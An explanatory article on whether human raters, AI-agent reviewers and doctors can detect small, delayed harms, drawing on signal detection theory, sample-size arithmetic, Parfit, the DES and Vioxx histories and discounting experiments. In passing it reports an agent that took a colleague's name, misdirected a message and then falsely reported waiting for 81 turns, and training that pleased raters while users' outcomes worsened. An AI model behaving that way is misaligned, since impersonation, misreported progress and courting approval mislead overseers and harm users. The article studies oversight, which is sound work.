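# Can human judges reliably detect small harms that are distant in time?

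## What counts as detecting a small and distant harm

Many decisions depend on judging whether an action may do slight damage much later. Drug regulators make such judgments about side effects. AI companies rely on them too, because people rate the answers used to train chatbots and check the work of AI agents. Whether people judge such harms well depends partly on the evidence and partly on what counts as success.

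Suppose a judge has five minutes to compare two chatbot answers to a user who asked whether to buy $200 headphones in four instalments. Both answers explain the plan correctly. The plainer one suggests waiting two months and paying in full, while the friendlier one adds that instalments are a handy way to fit treats into a budget. Nothing in the friendlier answer is false, but a few of the people who read it will start paying for most things in instalments, and a year later some of them will be losing perhaps $60 a year to late fees. The judge has to pick the better answer, and will never meet the user or see the fees.

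### Small harms and distant harms

A judge is anyone who has to say whether an action is harmful. Judges are raters when their verdicts train a model, as in the headphones case, and reviewers when they check an agent's work.

A small harm is slight for each person or improbable in each case, though it may add up over many cases. The two kinds are easy to confuse because they can produce the same total harm, but they are hard for a judge to detect for different reasons. If a chatbot gives the same advice to 1,000 people, a loss of $1 each and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,000 both cost the group about $1,000. The $1 loss occurs in every case but is hard to distinguish from normal changes in a household budget. The $1,000 loss would be obvious to anyone who saw it, but a judge who reads fifty of the conversations will most likely not come across one.

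*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists probability, severity and breadth as separate considerations in weighing a harm. For improbable harms, it recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and choosing the reply that is best for all of them together. Under this approach, a request can be too dangerous to answer even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and another can be fine to answer even if most senders intend harm, because they could do little with it.

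Harm can also build up as one person keeps using a system. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of the emotional harms that AI systems can do, describes cases where long exposure leaves a user worse off even if no single output is wrong. A judge who sees the outputs one at a time may find nothing to flag.

A distant harm appears well after the judge has to decide. The gap may be calendar time or intervening steps. The late fees are a year away, but only a few steps lead to them: the user reads the answer, forms a habit and misses some payments. With AI agents, the harm is often many steps away but close in calendar time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, so a task can have a long horizon and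 still finish within a few hours.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 98 actions that lasted 22 minutes. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and those two did the damage. A reviewer watching the renaming would have had to think many steps ahead, though only minutes ahead in time. Foreseeing many steps is hard even over a short time because errors compound. If the steps are independent, a judge who has a 90% chance of foreseeing each one correctly has about a 35% chance of foreseeing ten in a row.

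### Noticing, predicting, sizing and weighing

A rater must do four things to judge the headphones case correctly, and can fail at any one of them despite being good at the other three.

Noticing means seeing that there is something to assess. A rater who reads for accuracy and tone may take the line about treats as a pleasantry and pass over it, even though they would have foreseen the fees if somebody had pointed to the line. Predicting means foreseeing the outcome. A rater fails at this if they consider the line but wrongly conclude that people who like instalments pay them on time.

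Sizing is estimating how large the outcome is. A rater may expect late fees but put them at $5 a year when they are nearer $60. A rater may also get the figure right for one user but not consider the hundred thousand others who will read similar advice. This is a form of scope neglect, which means responding too little, or not at all, to the size of a harm or the number of people it affects. Weighing is deciding how much the outcome counts. A rater can identify the right users and estimate the fees and the total correctly, yet still choose the friendlier answer because a loss next year feels less important than the same loss now. Psychologists and economists call this temporal discounting.

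Mistakes in weighing are harder to establish than the others. If the fees come to $60, someone who expected $5 was wrong. Someone who thinks that $60 next year matters less than a pleasant conversation today may be wrong, or may hold a defensible view about other people's freedom to spend their money. Calling that judgment a mistake requires a standard, such as what the user would say a year later or what the rater would say on reflection.

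Studies usually test one or two of the steps. An experiment that tells participants what the harm is, how large it is and when it will arrive can show only how they weigh it. A forecasting tournament tests prediction but not noticing, because the organisers choose the questions. Research on business ethics has a similar limit. *Moral Intensity*, a review of 125 empirical papers on a model that Jones proposed in 1991, found that the magnitude of the consequences was consistently associated with people's ethical decisions, while their probability and immediacy were moderately associated with them. These associations don't show whether people facing a real decision judge the magnitude or the date correctly.

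All four steps depend on the judge having the relevant information. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat the oversight of AI systems as a search for cues, and first ask whether this information is available to the overseer in time. They then ask whether the overseer detects the cues (roughly, noticing) and interprets them correctly, which includes judging how likely and how severe a problem is (predicting and sizing). The rater with the headphones has two short texts that contain nothing about who will read them or how many instalment plans those people already have, and the rater can't learn this by reading more carefully.

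### Hits, false alarms and what "reliably" means

Measuring how well a judge detects harm requires the judge's verdicts on harmless cases as well as harmful ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, takes both into account.

| | Judge says "harmful" | Judge says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is harmful** | Hit | Miss |
| **Action is harmless** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

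The hit rate is the share of harmful cases the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases the judge flags. In the theory, these rates determine the judge's sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells harmful cases from harmless ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the judge requires before calling a case harmful. A judge who becomes more nervous lowers the criterion, which raises both rates without improving sensitivity.

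In the standard model, each case gives the judge an impression of harm, which can be weak or strong. The strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for harmful cases and one for harmless cases, and the judge flags any case whose impression is stronger than a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A judge who flags 80% of harmful cases and 20% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 1.7.

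A judge who calls every case harmful has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. This judge's sensitivity is zero, because the verdict is the same whether or not the case is harmful.

A judge can catch nearly every error while also rejecting much that is correct. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Together, the models rejected more than 99% of the faulty recommendations. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct ones, and 96% when they came with a more detailed account of the supposed checks. Counting only the errors it caught would have made that model look nearly flawless. The judges were machines and the evidence of each error was always on the screen, so the result bears on how to score a judge but hardly on whether people can foresee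 small, distant harms such as late fees. Overall accuracy can also mislead. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that people who perform equally well with an AI system's help may apply different thresholds of evidence and make different kinds of error.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using an AI system. For small and distant harms, "reliably" has to mean that the judge does better than both chance and a simple rule, and well enough for the decision at stake.

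A rater can do much better than chance and still be less accurate than a rule that calls every answer harmless. In an invented example, a rater sees 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful, a base rate of 5%. The rater flags 40 of the 50 harmful answers and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. This is much better than chance, since random flagging would pick out about the same share of each group. But the rater classifies only 800 answers correctly, while the rule classifies 950 correctly.

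Whether the rater or the rule is better depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm. The rater misses 10 harms and raises 190 false alarms, while the rule misses 50 and raises none. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the rater's errors are as bad as 290 false alarms and the rule's as bad as 500. If a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the totals are 210 and 100, and the company would do better with the rule. The two are equally good when a miss is 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

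The rater could flag fewer answers. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the criterion that maximises the expected value of the payoffs. But even with the best criterion, a judge of small harms needs more sensitivity than a judge of large and common ones to be worth consulting. When a harm is slight, each miss does little damage, and when it is improbable, the base rate is low and false alarms far outnumber hits. Calling everything harmless is also a weak baseline, and a company could instead flag every answer that speaks well of borrowing.

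### Why AI training and AI agents raise the question

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) divides into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on selected examples of prompts and responses. Raters then compare different responses to the same prompt, and their choices train a separate reward model to score each response. The gap between two scores predicts which response a rater would prefer. Finally, the developers optimise the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point.

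*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the rater preferred the second answer. A rater can look up the president's name in seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes some early work on learning from human feedback in which people compared segments of Atari play and simulated robot movement, so they could watch the behaviour they were judging. Advice about instalments is different because its value depends on what the user does afterwards.

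If raters lean slightly towards the friendlier answer, the reward model will score cheerfulness about borrowing slightly higher. Optimisation can carry that preference into conversations that no rater ever saw, so an oversight that mattered little in one comparison can become a general tendency. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that RLHF relies mainly on immediate ratings, which makes the rater's verdict depend on a forecast. Such ratings are foresight feedback, given before the consequences are known, whereas hindsight feedback is given after the rater has seen the consequences or a simulation of them. The chatbot can also influence the forecast, because an answer that makes the purchase sound wise raises the rater's expectations along with the user's. In simulated shopping conversations, Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction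 while users' actual outcomes got worse.

Long-horizon agents involve the other kind of distance. These are AI systems that work through many steps, over hours or days, with little human input. Each consists of a language model and software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and retry what failed. *LHAW* (2026) describes the typical task as dozens to hundreds of sequential actions during which the agent can ask for human help, but each question interrupts somebody, delays the work and reduces the user's confidence. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result and turned to its human about two dozen times.

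A reviewer of such an agent has to judge a step, or a finished trajectory (the full record of the agent's steps in one task), without having followed the work. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared after a median gap of another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A human reviewer might have noticed that evidence in time. But because all 95 runs had failed, the figures indicate only how often a reviewer could have caught the error, not how often a reviewer would raise a false alarm. Successful runs may contain plenty of evidence that looks just as bad.

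## How much evidence a small harm needs, and the record of drug safety

Even a reviewer who read every trajectory in full and with constant attention would miss some small harms, because a harm can be so slight or so improbable that the cases one person sees contain no sign of it. The calculations below show how severe this limit is. The history of drug safety shows how it works in practice, because doctors and regulators have spent decades looking for small and distant harms and later learned which ones they had missed.

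### What a judge can learn by counting cases

Suppose the company behind the headphones advice gives the plainer answer to one random group of users and the friendlier answer to another. A year later, it counts how many people in each group have fallen behind on their payments. Suppose the true rates are 1% and 1.1%.

The groups have to be large enough for the extra 0.1 percentage points to stand out from chance differences. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80% chance of finding a difference that does exist. The second figure is the experiment's statistical power. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

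n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 1% and 1.1%, the formula gives about 163,000 people per group. If the friendlier answer doubled the rate to 2%, about 2,300 per group would be enough. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number of people, and a rise from 1% to 1.05% would take about 637,000 per group.

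A rater might see a few thousand conversations in a year, but has no comparison group and never learns who fell behind on payments. Raters therefore can't learn from experience that the friendlier answer is slightly worse. They may still work it out by thinking about how people use instalment plans, but they would have no way to check their reasoning.

A run of cases without any harm is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a harm has probability p in each case, the chance that n independent cases all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A judge who has seen n harmless cases can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, used it to calculate that 1,250 patients without a liver problem would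 still be consistent with a rate of up to 2.4 per 1,000. A judge who has read fifty harmless conversations can rule out only rates above about 6%.

The rule also assumes that the judge would recognise the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, warns against treating "zero events" as proof of safety and recommends asking how thoroughly, and for how long, the investigators looked. A judge who recognises only half of the harmful cases can rule out only rates above 6/n. If the harm takes a year to appear and the judge looks for a month, the apparently harmless cases set no limit on its rate.

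Flagging individual cases is a different problem, because most flags can be wrong when the harm is rare. A judge who catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2.9. If the harm occurs in 1 case in 1,000, then 100,000 cases include 100 harmful ones. The judge flags 90 of those, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 90 of the 5,085 flags are correct, or 1.8%, a share known as the positive predictive value.

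Such an alarm still raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1.8%, which may justify a quick second check. But about 55 in every 56 alarms will be false. For half the alarms to be correct, the judge would have to keep the same hit rate while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09%, which requires a d′ of about 4.4.

### Why harms this small can matter

A harm that no single judge could detect can still be large in total. If a product does harm in 1 of every 100,000 uses and people use it a billion times, it does harm 10,000 times. By the rule of three, a judge who reviewed 50 uses every working day would need about 24 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful use.

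In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that ignoring small or improbable harms is a mistake in "moral mathematics". For improbable harms, his argument is about expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. It may be reasonable to disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer can't disregard a one-in-a-million daily chance that a component will fail catastrophically. With many components in many reactors, there will soon have been a million chances for such a failure.

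Slight harms are harder to argue about because some are too slight to feel. Parfit's main example concerns a benefit. A thousand wounded men lie in a desert, in pain from thirst. A thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will share the water equally among the men. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Once the first hundred people have poured, no man could notice the difference one more pint makes. If unnoticeable effects don't count, the other nine hundred people have no reason to pour, although their water would relieve a great deal of pain.

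Parfit argues for this in steps. If a pain can't become less bad unless the person could notice the change, then a man's thirst is at least as bad after 101 contributions of water as after 100, at least as bad after 102 as after 101, and so on up to 1,000. A whole pint (1,000 contributions) would then relieve his thirst no better than a tenth of a pint (100 contributions), which is absurd. Parfit concludes that a pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice. Anyone who denies this must give up the assumption that "at least as bad as" carries over from one step to the next, and so admit that many acts can together change a pain that none of them changes alone.

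The same reasoning applies to harm. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an unnoticeable amount. The victims end up in severe pain, yet no torturer has made any of them feel worse. Parfit holds that each torturer acts very wrongly, either because each adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand people, which makes a large total, or because each belongs to a group that together causes great suffering.

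Parfit raises a serious objection to the first explanation. Suppose that only one torturer comes to work, on a day when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and presses the button once. This press has the same effect as one press on an ordinary day. If the ordinary torturers' acts are wrong because tiny pains add up, this act is equally wrong. Many people believe that it isn't, because no victim will notice any result. Parfit is inclined to condemn the lone torturer, but he finds the opposite view plausible and so prefers to rely on what groups do together. This makes a single act harder to judge, because its wrongness then depends on what other people are doing, which the judge may not know. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers, but finds the main arguments highly questionable, including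 the claim about unnoticeable changes in pain.

The objection has less force against harms that people feel. Someone who pays $60 in late fees knows the money is gone, even if they don't know that a chatbot's advice contributed. Parfit illustrates the distinction with a dose of radiation that causes a fatal cancer many years later, where the harm is obvious and only its cause is hidden. Drug side effects are usually like this.

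### Diethylstilbestrol and a rare cancer

Doctors gave diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen developed in 1938, to pregnant women to try to prevent miscarriage. Four clinical trials in the early 1950s found no evidence that it worked, according to *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011), and its use declined but did not stop. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a case report on a patient with the cancer that DES can cause, gives an estimate that two to four million pregnant women were treated with DES or similar drugs.

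Between 1966 and 1969, Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, saw young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Doctors knew this cancer in older women, but "none of us had heard of it in young people", Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, the first clue to the cause came when a patient mentioned that her mother had taken the drug DES during the pregnancy, and the doctors then asked the other patients about it.

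Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer published a study of the link in 1971, which Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* describes. For each of eight patients, they found four women without the cancer who had been born at the same hospital within five days of the patient. They asked all the mothers about their pregnancies, including drugs, smoking, bleeding, X-rays and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES. Even if one in ten pregnant women took the drug at the time, the chance of finding at least seven users among eight mothers by coincidence is less than one in a million. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned the use of DES in pregnancy the same year.

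Seven of the eight patients came from the series that had prompted the suspicion. That would have been a serious problem if the association had been weak, but it was very strong, and later studies confirmed it.

Eight cases were enough because the cancer almost never occurred in young women otherwise. If a drug causes a harm in 1 patient in 1,000 and nothing else causes it, observing about 3,000 patients gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a doctor who sees two or three will want to know why. If the drug instead adds 1 case in 1,000 to an illness that already affects 1% of people, detecting the increase takes two groups of 163,000 patients each. The drug causes the same amount of harm in both situations, but in the second its cases are mixed in with ten times as many that have other causes.

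The doctors who prescribed DES had a much worse chance than Herbst of detecting the harm. The case report puts the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 750 exposed daughters. Herbst's team noted that one Boston maternity hospital had treated 675 patients with DES. Those patients would have had roughly 340 daughters, with fewer than one expected cancer among them. An obstetrician who kept in touch with every family for twenty years could easily have seen no cases. Doctors treating the daughters noticed the cluster long after other doctors had written the prescriptions.

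A prescriber in 1955 could, however, have read the trials. The trials could not reveal a cancer that was still more than ten years away, but they had found no benefit, and without a benefit even a small unknown risk is a reason not to prescribe. A judge who can't detect a harm can sometimes still see that there is little benefit to outweigh it.

DES also caused less distinctive harms. Later studies linked it to infertility and other reproductive problems. Infertility has many causes, so a doctor treating it had little reason to ask what the patient's mother had taken decades earlier. The cancer risk also continued past youth. The case report mentions patients as old as 55, and *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) found higher rates among women born in the DES years than among women born earlier.

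### Rofecoxib and common heart attacks

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was a painkiller designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. It increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are already common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis.

Researchers could not clearly predict from biology whether rofecoxib would harm the heart. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, explain that rofecoxib blocks an enzyme present in inflamed artery walls, so it might have protected the heart. But blocking the enzyme also raises blood pressure and reduces a substance that widens blood vessels and stops platelets from clumping, so the drug might equally have harmed the heart.

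In 2000, a trial called VIGOR found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The harm was visible in the data, but the difference was at first wrongly attributed to naproxen protecting the heart. A pooled analysis of 23 trials, with more than 28,000 patients, also seemed reassuring because it found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. But those trials observed patients for only roughly six months on average, or about 14,000 patient-years in total.

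The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevents bowel polyps. Bresalier and colleagues randomly assigned 1,287 patients to rofecoxib and 1,299 to placebo for three years. Committees that didn't know each patient's treatment confirmed every heart attack, stroke or other clotting event. The trial stopped in September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug the same month.

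| Period | Rofecoxib: events (rate per 100 patient-years) | Placebo: events (rate per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |

The risk nearly doubled, but it started low, so there was about one extra event for every 140 patients treated for a year. A doctor with 50 patients like those in the trial would expect about two events in three years instead of one. Neither event would look different from an ordinary heart attack or stroke, and two in three years would not seem unusual.

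The APPROVe trial was only just large enough to detect the harm. If each patient-year counts as a case, the sample-size formula gives about 3,400 per group for a difference between 0.78% and 1.50%. The trial had 3,059 patient-years on rofecoxib and 3,327 on placebo.

The trial was much too small to show when the risk began. The original paper reported that the increase became apparent after 18 months, and Merck used this to argue that shorter courses had not caused harm. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected its description of the statistical test behind the claim. Physician's First Watch (2006) reported that the journal's statistical consultant, Stephen Lagakos, saw no basis in the data for calling a shorter course safe, while Merck stood by the 18-month figure. HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study* describes a letter from the cardiologist Steven Nissen,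 who argued that the two groups began to diverge within four to six months. Lagakos also noted that 32% of the rofecoxib patients and 25% of the placebo patients had stopped treatment early, which may have biased the comparison.

The data from the first 18 months were too imprecise to settle the matter for either side. The interval for the relative risk runs from 0.64 to 2.15, which is consistent with a drug that cuts the risk by a third or one that doubles it. Confirming an increase as small as the one observed in that period, from 1.13% to 1.33%, would take about 48,000 patient-years per group, and the trial had around 1,700. The sharp contrast between the groups in the later period is also largely due to a two-thirds fall in the placebo group's rate. If that rate had stayed at 1.13%, the later relative risk would have been about 1.5 instead of 4.45.

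A longer follow-up, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), counted heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths, and found 59 in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk did not change much over time, which is compatible with the risk starting early, but the investigators said the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions, as MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* reports. Studies of ordinary patients support an early risk more strongly. *Cardiovascular Risk with Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a review of such studies, found seven that reported on new users of rofecoxib, five of which detected a higher risk within 30 days. Patients in these studies chose their drugs with their doctors rather than being assigned them at random, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the result. On balance, the 18-month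 delay probably resulted from small numbers.

More than 80 million people took rofecoxib. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, give a figure of potentially 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. This is probably too high, because it applies to every user the excess rate of these events found in a trial whose patients took the drug for more than two years on average. But even a tenth of that total would be a very large harm, and few of the doctors who prescribed the drug could have detected it among their own patients.

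### What doctors report

Once a drug is on sale, regulators depend heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they suspect that a drug has done harm. The system works only if somebody notices a possible connection and reports it. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites an estimate from 2006 that only 5–10% of adverse reactions are reported.

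Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, examined how early two kinds of data could have linked rofecoxib to heart attacks. Health records covering about 30 million people in four European countries showed a strong association by the third quarter of 2000. The World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports received its first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected cause in late 2003, and the association there did not reach the usual statistical threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. The database eventually received 2,422 such reports, 93% of them about heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal.

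Patadia and colleagues suggest that doctors don't readily blame a drug for an illness with many causes, especially when the disease they are treating also raises the risk. But some doctors did suspect rofecoxib. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the reactions reported for the drug from 1999 onwards, and that physicians filed most of the earliest reports. This finding is hard to reconcile with a first report in late 2003. The two studies do agree about the effect of publicity. After VIGOR, reports from physicians stayed level while reports from lawyers grew substantially.

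Moslemzadeh and colleagues repeated the exercise with British general practice records. They first compared 3,218 patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and found a statistically significant link with current rofecoxib use after three years of sales. They then compared each affected patient's use of the drug shortly before the event with their use in earlier months, and found the link after two years. This second method removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as unchanging smoking habits. However, it can exaggerate a risk while a drug is becoming more popular, because patients are then more likely to be taking it in later months even if it is harmless.

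These studies are good evidence that pooled records can reveal harms that individual doctors miss, but they probably make detection look easier than it would have been at the time. Both teams knew which drug and which illness to examine, so their results show that the methods can detect a real harm but provide little information about false alarms. A regulator in 2000 would have had to screen many drugs against many illnesses, most of them unrelated, and would have faced the same low predictive value as the judge with 5,085 alarms. Patadia and colleagues' early estimate, a 4.5-fold risk, is also more than twice the APPROVe figure, and they warn that their method does not correct for other differences between users and non-users.

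### What doctors expect

Once researchers have measured a harm, doctors need only know roughly how large it is. *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2017) reviewed 48 studies in which 13,011 clinicians estimated benefits or harms. A majority of participants estimated correctly for only 13% of the 69 harms and 11% of the 28 benefits. Their errors more often favoured treatment. A majority underestimated the harm for 34% of outcomes and overestimated it for 5%, while a majority overestimated the benefit for 32% and underestimated it for 9%.

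These studies tested how well clinicians could estimate the size of a harm. The researchers named the harm, so the clinicians didn't have to notice it, and the correct answer was already known. According to The Rheumatologist, 20 of the 48 studies dealt with medical imaging, where one of the harms is a small risk of cancer years after a scan. Clinicians never see which patients would have stayed well without the scan, so they have little to learn from besides published figures.

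The errors don't always favour treatment. *GPs’ understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, a survey of British general practitioners, found that they overestimated harms as well as benefits. The paper attributes this to general practitioners seeing the same patients over a long period and so witnessing more side effects. If that is right, seeing more side effects raised their estimates of harm without making them accurate.

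## Experiments on how people weigh delayed losses

A doctor who knows exactly how likely and how severe a side effect is must still decide how much weight to give it, and may give it less because it is years away. Experiments on temporal discounting measure this tendency, so they are evidence only about how people weigh harms they already know about.

### How researchers measure discounting

In most experiments, participants make a series of choices. In *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*, Mansell, Li and Hardisty (2024) gave one group 17 choices between paying some amount today and paying $100 in three months. The amount today ranged from $25 to $105 in steps of $5. Someone who chooses to pay today when the amount is $90, but to wait when it is $95, treats the later loss as equal to losing about $92.50 now.

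In a matching task, participants fill in a missing amount, such as the payment today that would be as bad as paying $100 in three months. *Comparing mixed intertemporal tradeoffs with pure gains or pure losses* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that matching tends to produce lower discount rates than choosing, so a person's measured rate depends partly on the method.

Researchers use a formula to turn these answers into a rate. In exponential discounting, an outcome loses the same percentage of its weight with every year of delay:

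V = A ÷ (1 + r)ᴰ

A loss of size A that is due in D years has a present value of V = A ÷ (1 + r)ᴰ, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 5% a year, a loss of 100 due in 25 years counts now as 100 ÷ 1.05²⁵, or about 30.

In hyperbolic discounting, each further year of delay takes off a smaller percentage than the one before:

V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

With k set at 0.05 per year, the two formulas agree about a loss that is one year away and then separate.

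| Delay of a loss of 100 | Exponential, r = 5% | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95 | 95 |
| 25 years | 30 | 44 |
| 100 years | 0.8 | 17 |

A hyperbolic discounter can also change their mind about which of two harms is worse just because time has passed. Suppose someone with a k of 0.5 per year must pay either $100 on a certain date or $130 a year after it. Five years before the first date, the payments count as about $29 and $33, so the person prefers to pay the $100. When the date arrives, the $100 counts in full and the $130 counts as only $87, so the person puts off the payment and pays $30 more. An exponential discounter would make the same choice at both times.

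People who discount delayed outcomes will accept a smaller gain to have it sooner and a larger loss to have it later. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* illustrates this with a discount rate (k) of 0.003 per day, which makes $900 in a year count as about $430 now. A person with this rate would rather gain $450 now than $900 in a year, and would rather lose $900 in a year than $450 now.

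Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt found in *Intertemporal Tradeoffs for Gains and Losses* that a constant discount rate best fit about 40% of their participants, while a falling rate better fit the rest.

### The magnitude effect and the sign effect

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later to make up for not receiving a smaller sum immediately. On average, they regarded $15 now as equal to $60 in a year, $250 as equal to $350, and $3,000 as equal to $4,000. The smallest sum had to quadruple, while the largest had to grow by only a third. Many later experiments with gains have also found that people discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, a pattern known as the magnitude effect.

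Thaler also asked people to imagine a traffic fine that they could pay now or later, and to say how much they would pay if they could wait three months, a year or three years. They discounted these losses much less than gains, a pattern called the sign effect. *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?* puts Thaler's discount rates for gains at three to ten times those for losses.

Larger studies have confirmed the sign effect for small sums. Mansell and colleagues recruited about 7,000 people online and assigned them to gains, losses or a mixture of the two. People facing gains made an average of 10.3 patient choices out of 17 (waiting for the larger gain), while people facing losses made 13.7 (paying the smaller loss at once). Given the amounts on offer, these averages mean that people valued a $100 gain in three months at about $74 today, and treated a $100 loss in three months as equal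 to losing about $91 today.

Ma and colleagues gave Chinese participants 27 choices involving sums of 11 to 85 yuan (roughly $2 to $13) and delays of 7 to 186 days. At the students' average discount rate (k, averaged on a logarithmic scale), a gain 30 days away kept 61% of its value and a loss kept 96%. In a larger online sample, the figures were 70% and 95%.

Discounting a loss by 4% or 5% for a month's delay is not trivial, and the $91 figure would equal a rate of about 46% a year if people discounted exponentially. That rate would be far too steep for decisions about the next generation. Nobody should extend these rates to decades, though, because the delays in the experiments were only weeks or months and hyperbolic discounters apply much of their discount early.

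The magnitude effect and the sign effect can have opposite implications for small, delayed harms. If the magnitude effect applies to losses as well as gains, people will discount a $60 late fee more steeply than a $6,000 one, so a small, distant harm will count for less both because it is small and because its delay is discounted more steeply. If the magnitude effect applies only to gains, only the sign effect is relevant, and the judge may give a late fee next year nearly its full weight.

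### Whether people discount small losses

*Discounting of delayed and probabilistic losses over a wide range of amounts* (Green, Myerson and colleagues, 2014) provides the clearest evidence against a magnitude effect for losses. College students chose between making a hypothetical payment immediately and making a larger one later, with amounts from $20 to $500,000. The amount had little or no systematic effect on how steeply they discounted the delayed payment.

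The students also chose between certain payments and larger payments that they might not have to make. How steeply a student discounted delayed losses did not correlate with how steeply they discounted improbable ones. A judge who gives too little weight to delayed harms may therefore give enough weight to unlikely ones, so testing judges on one kind of harm would be a poor way to predict how they weigh the other.

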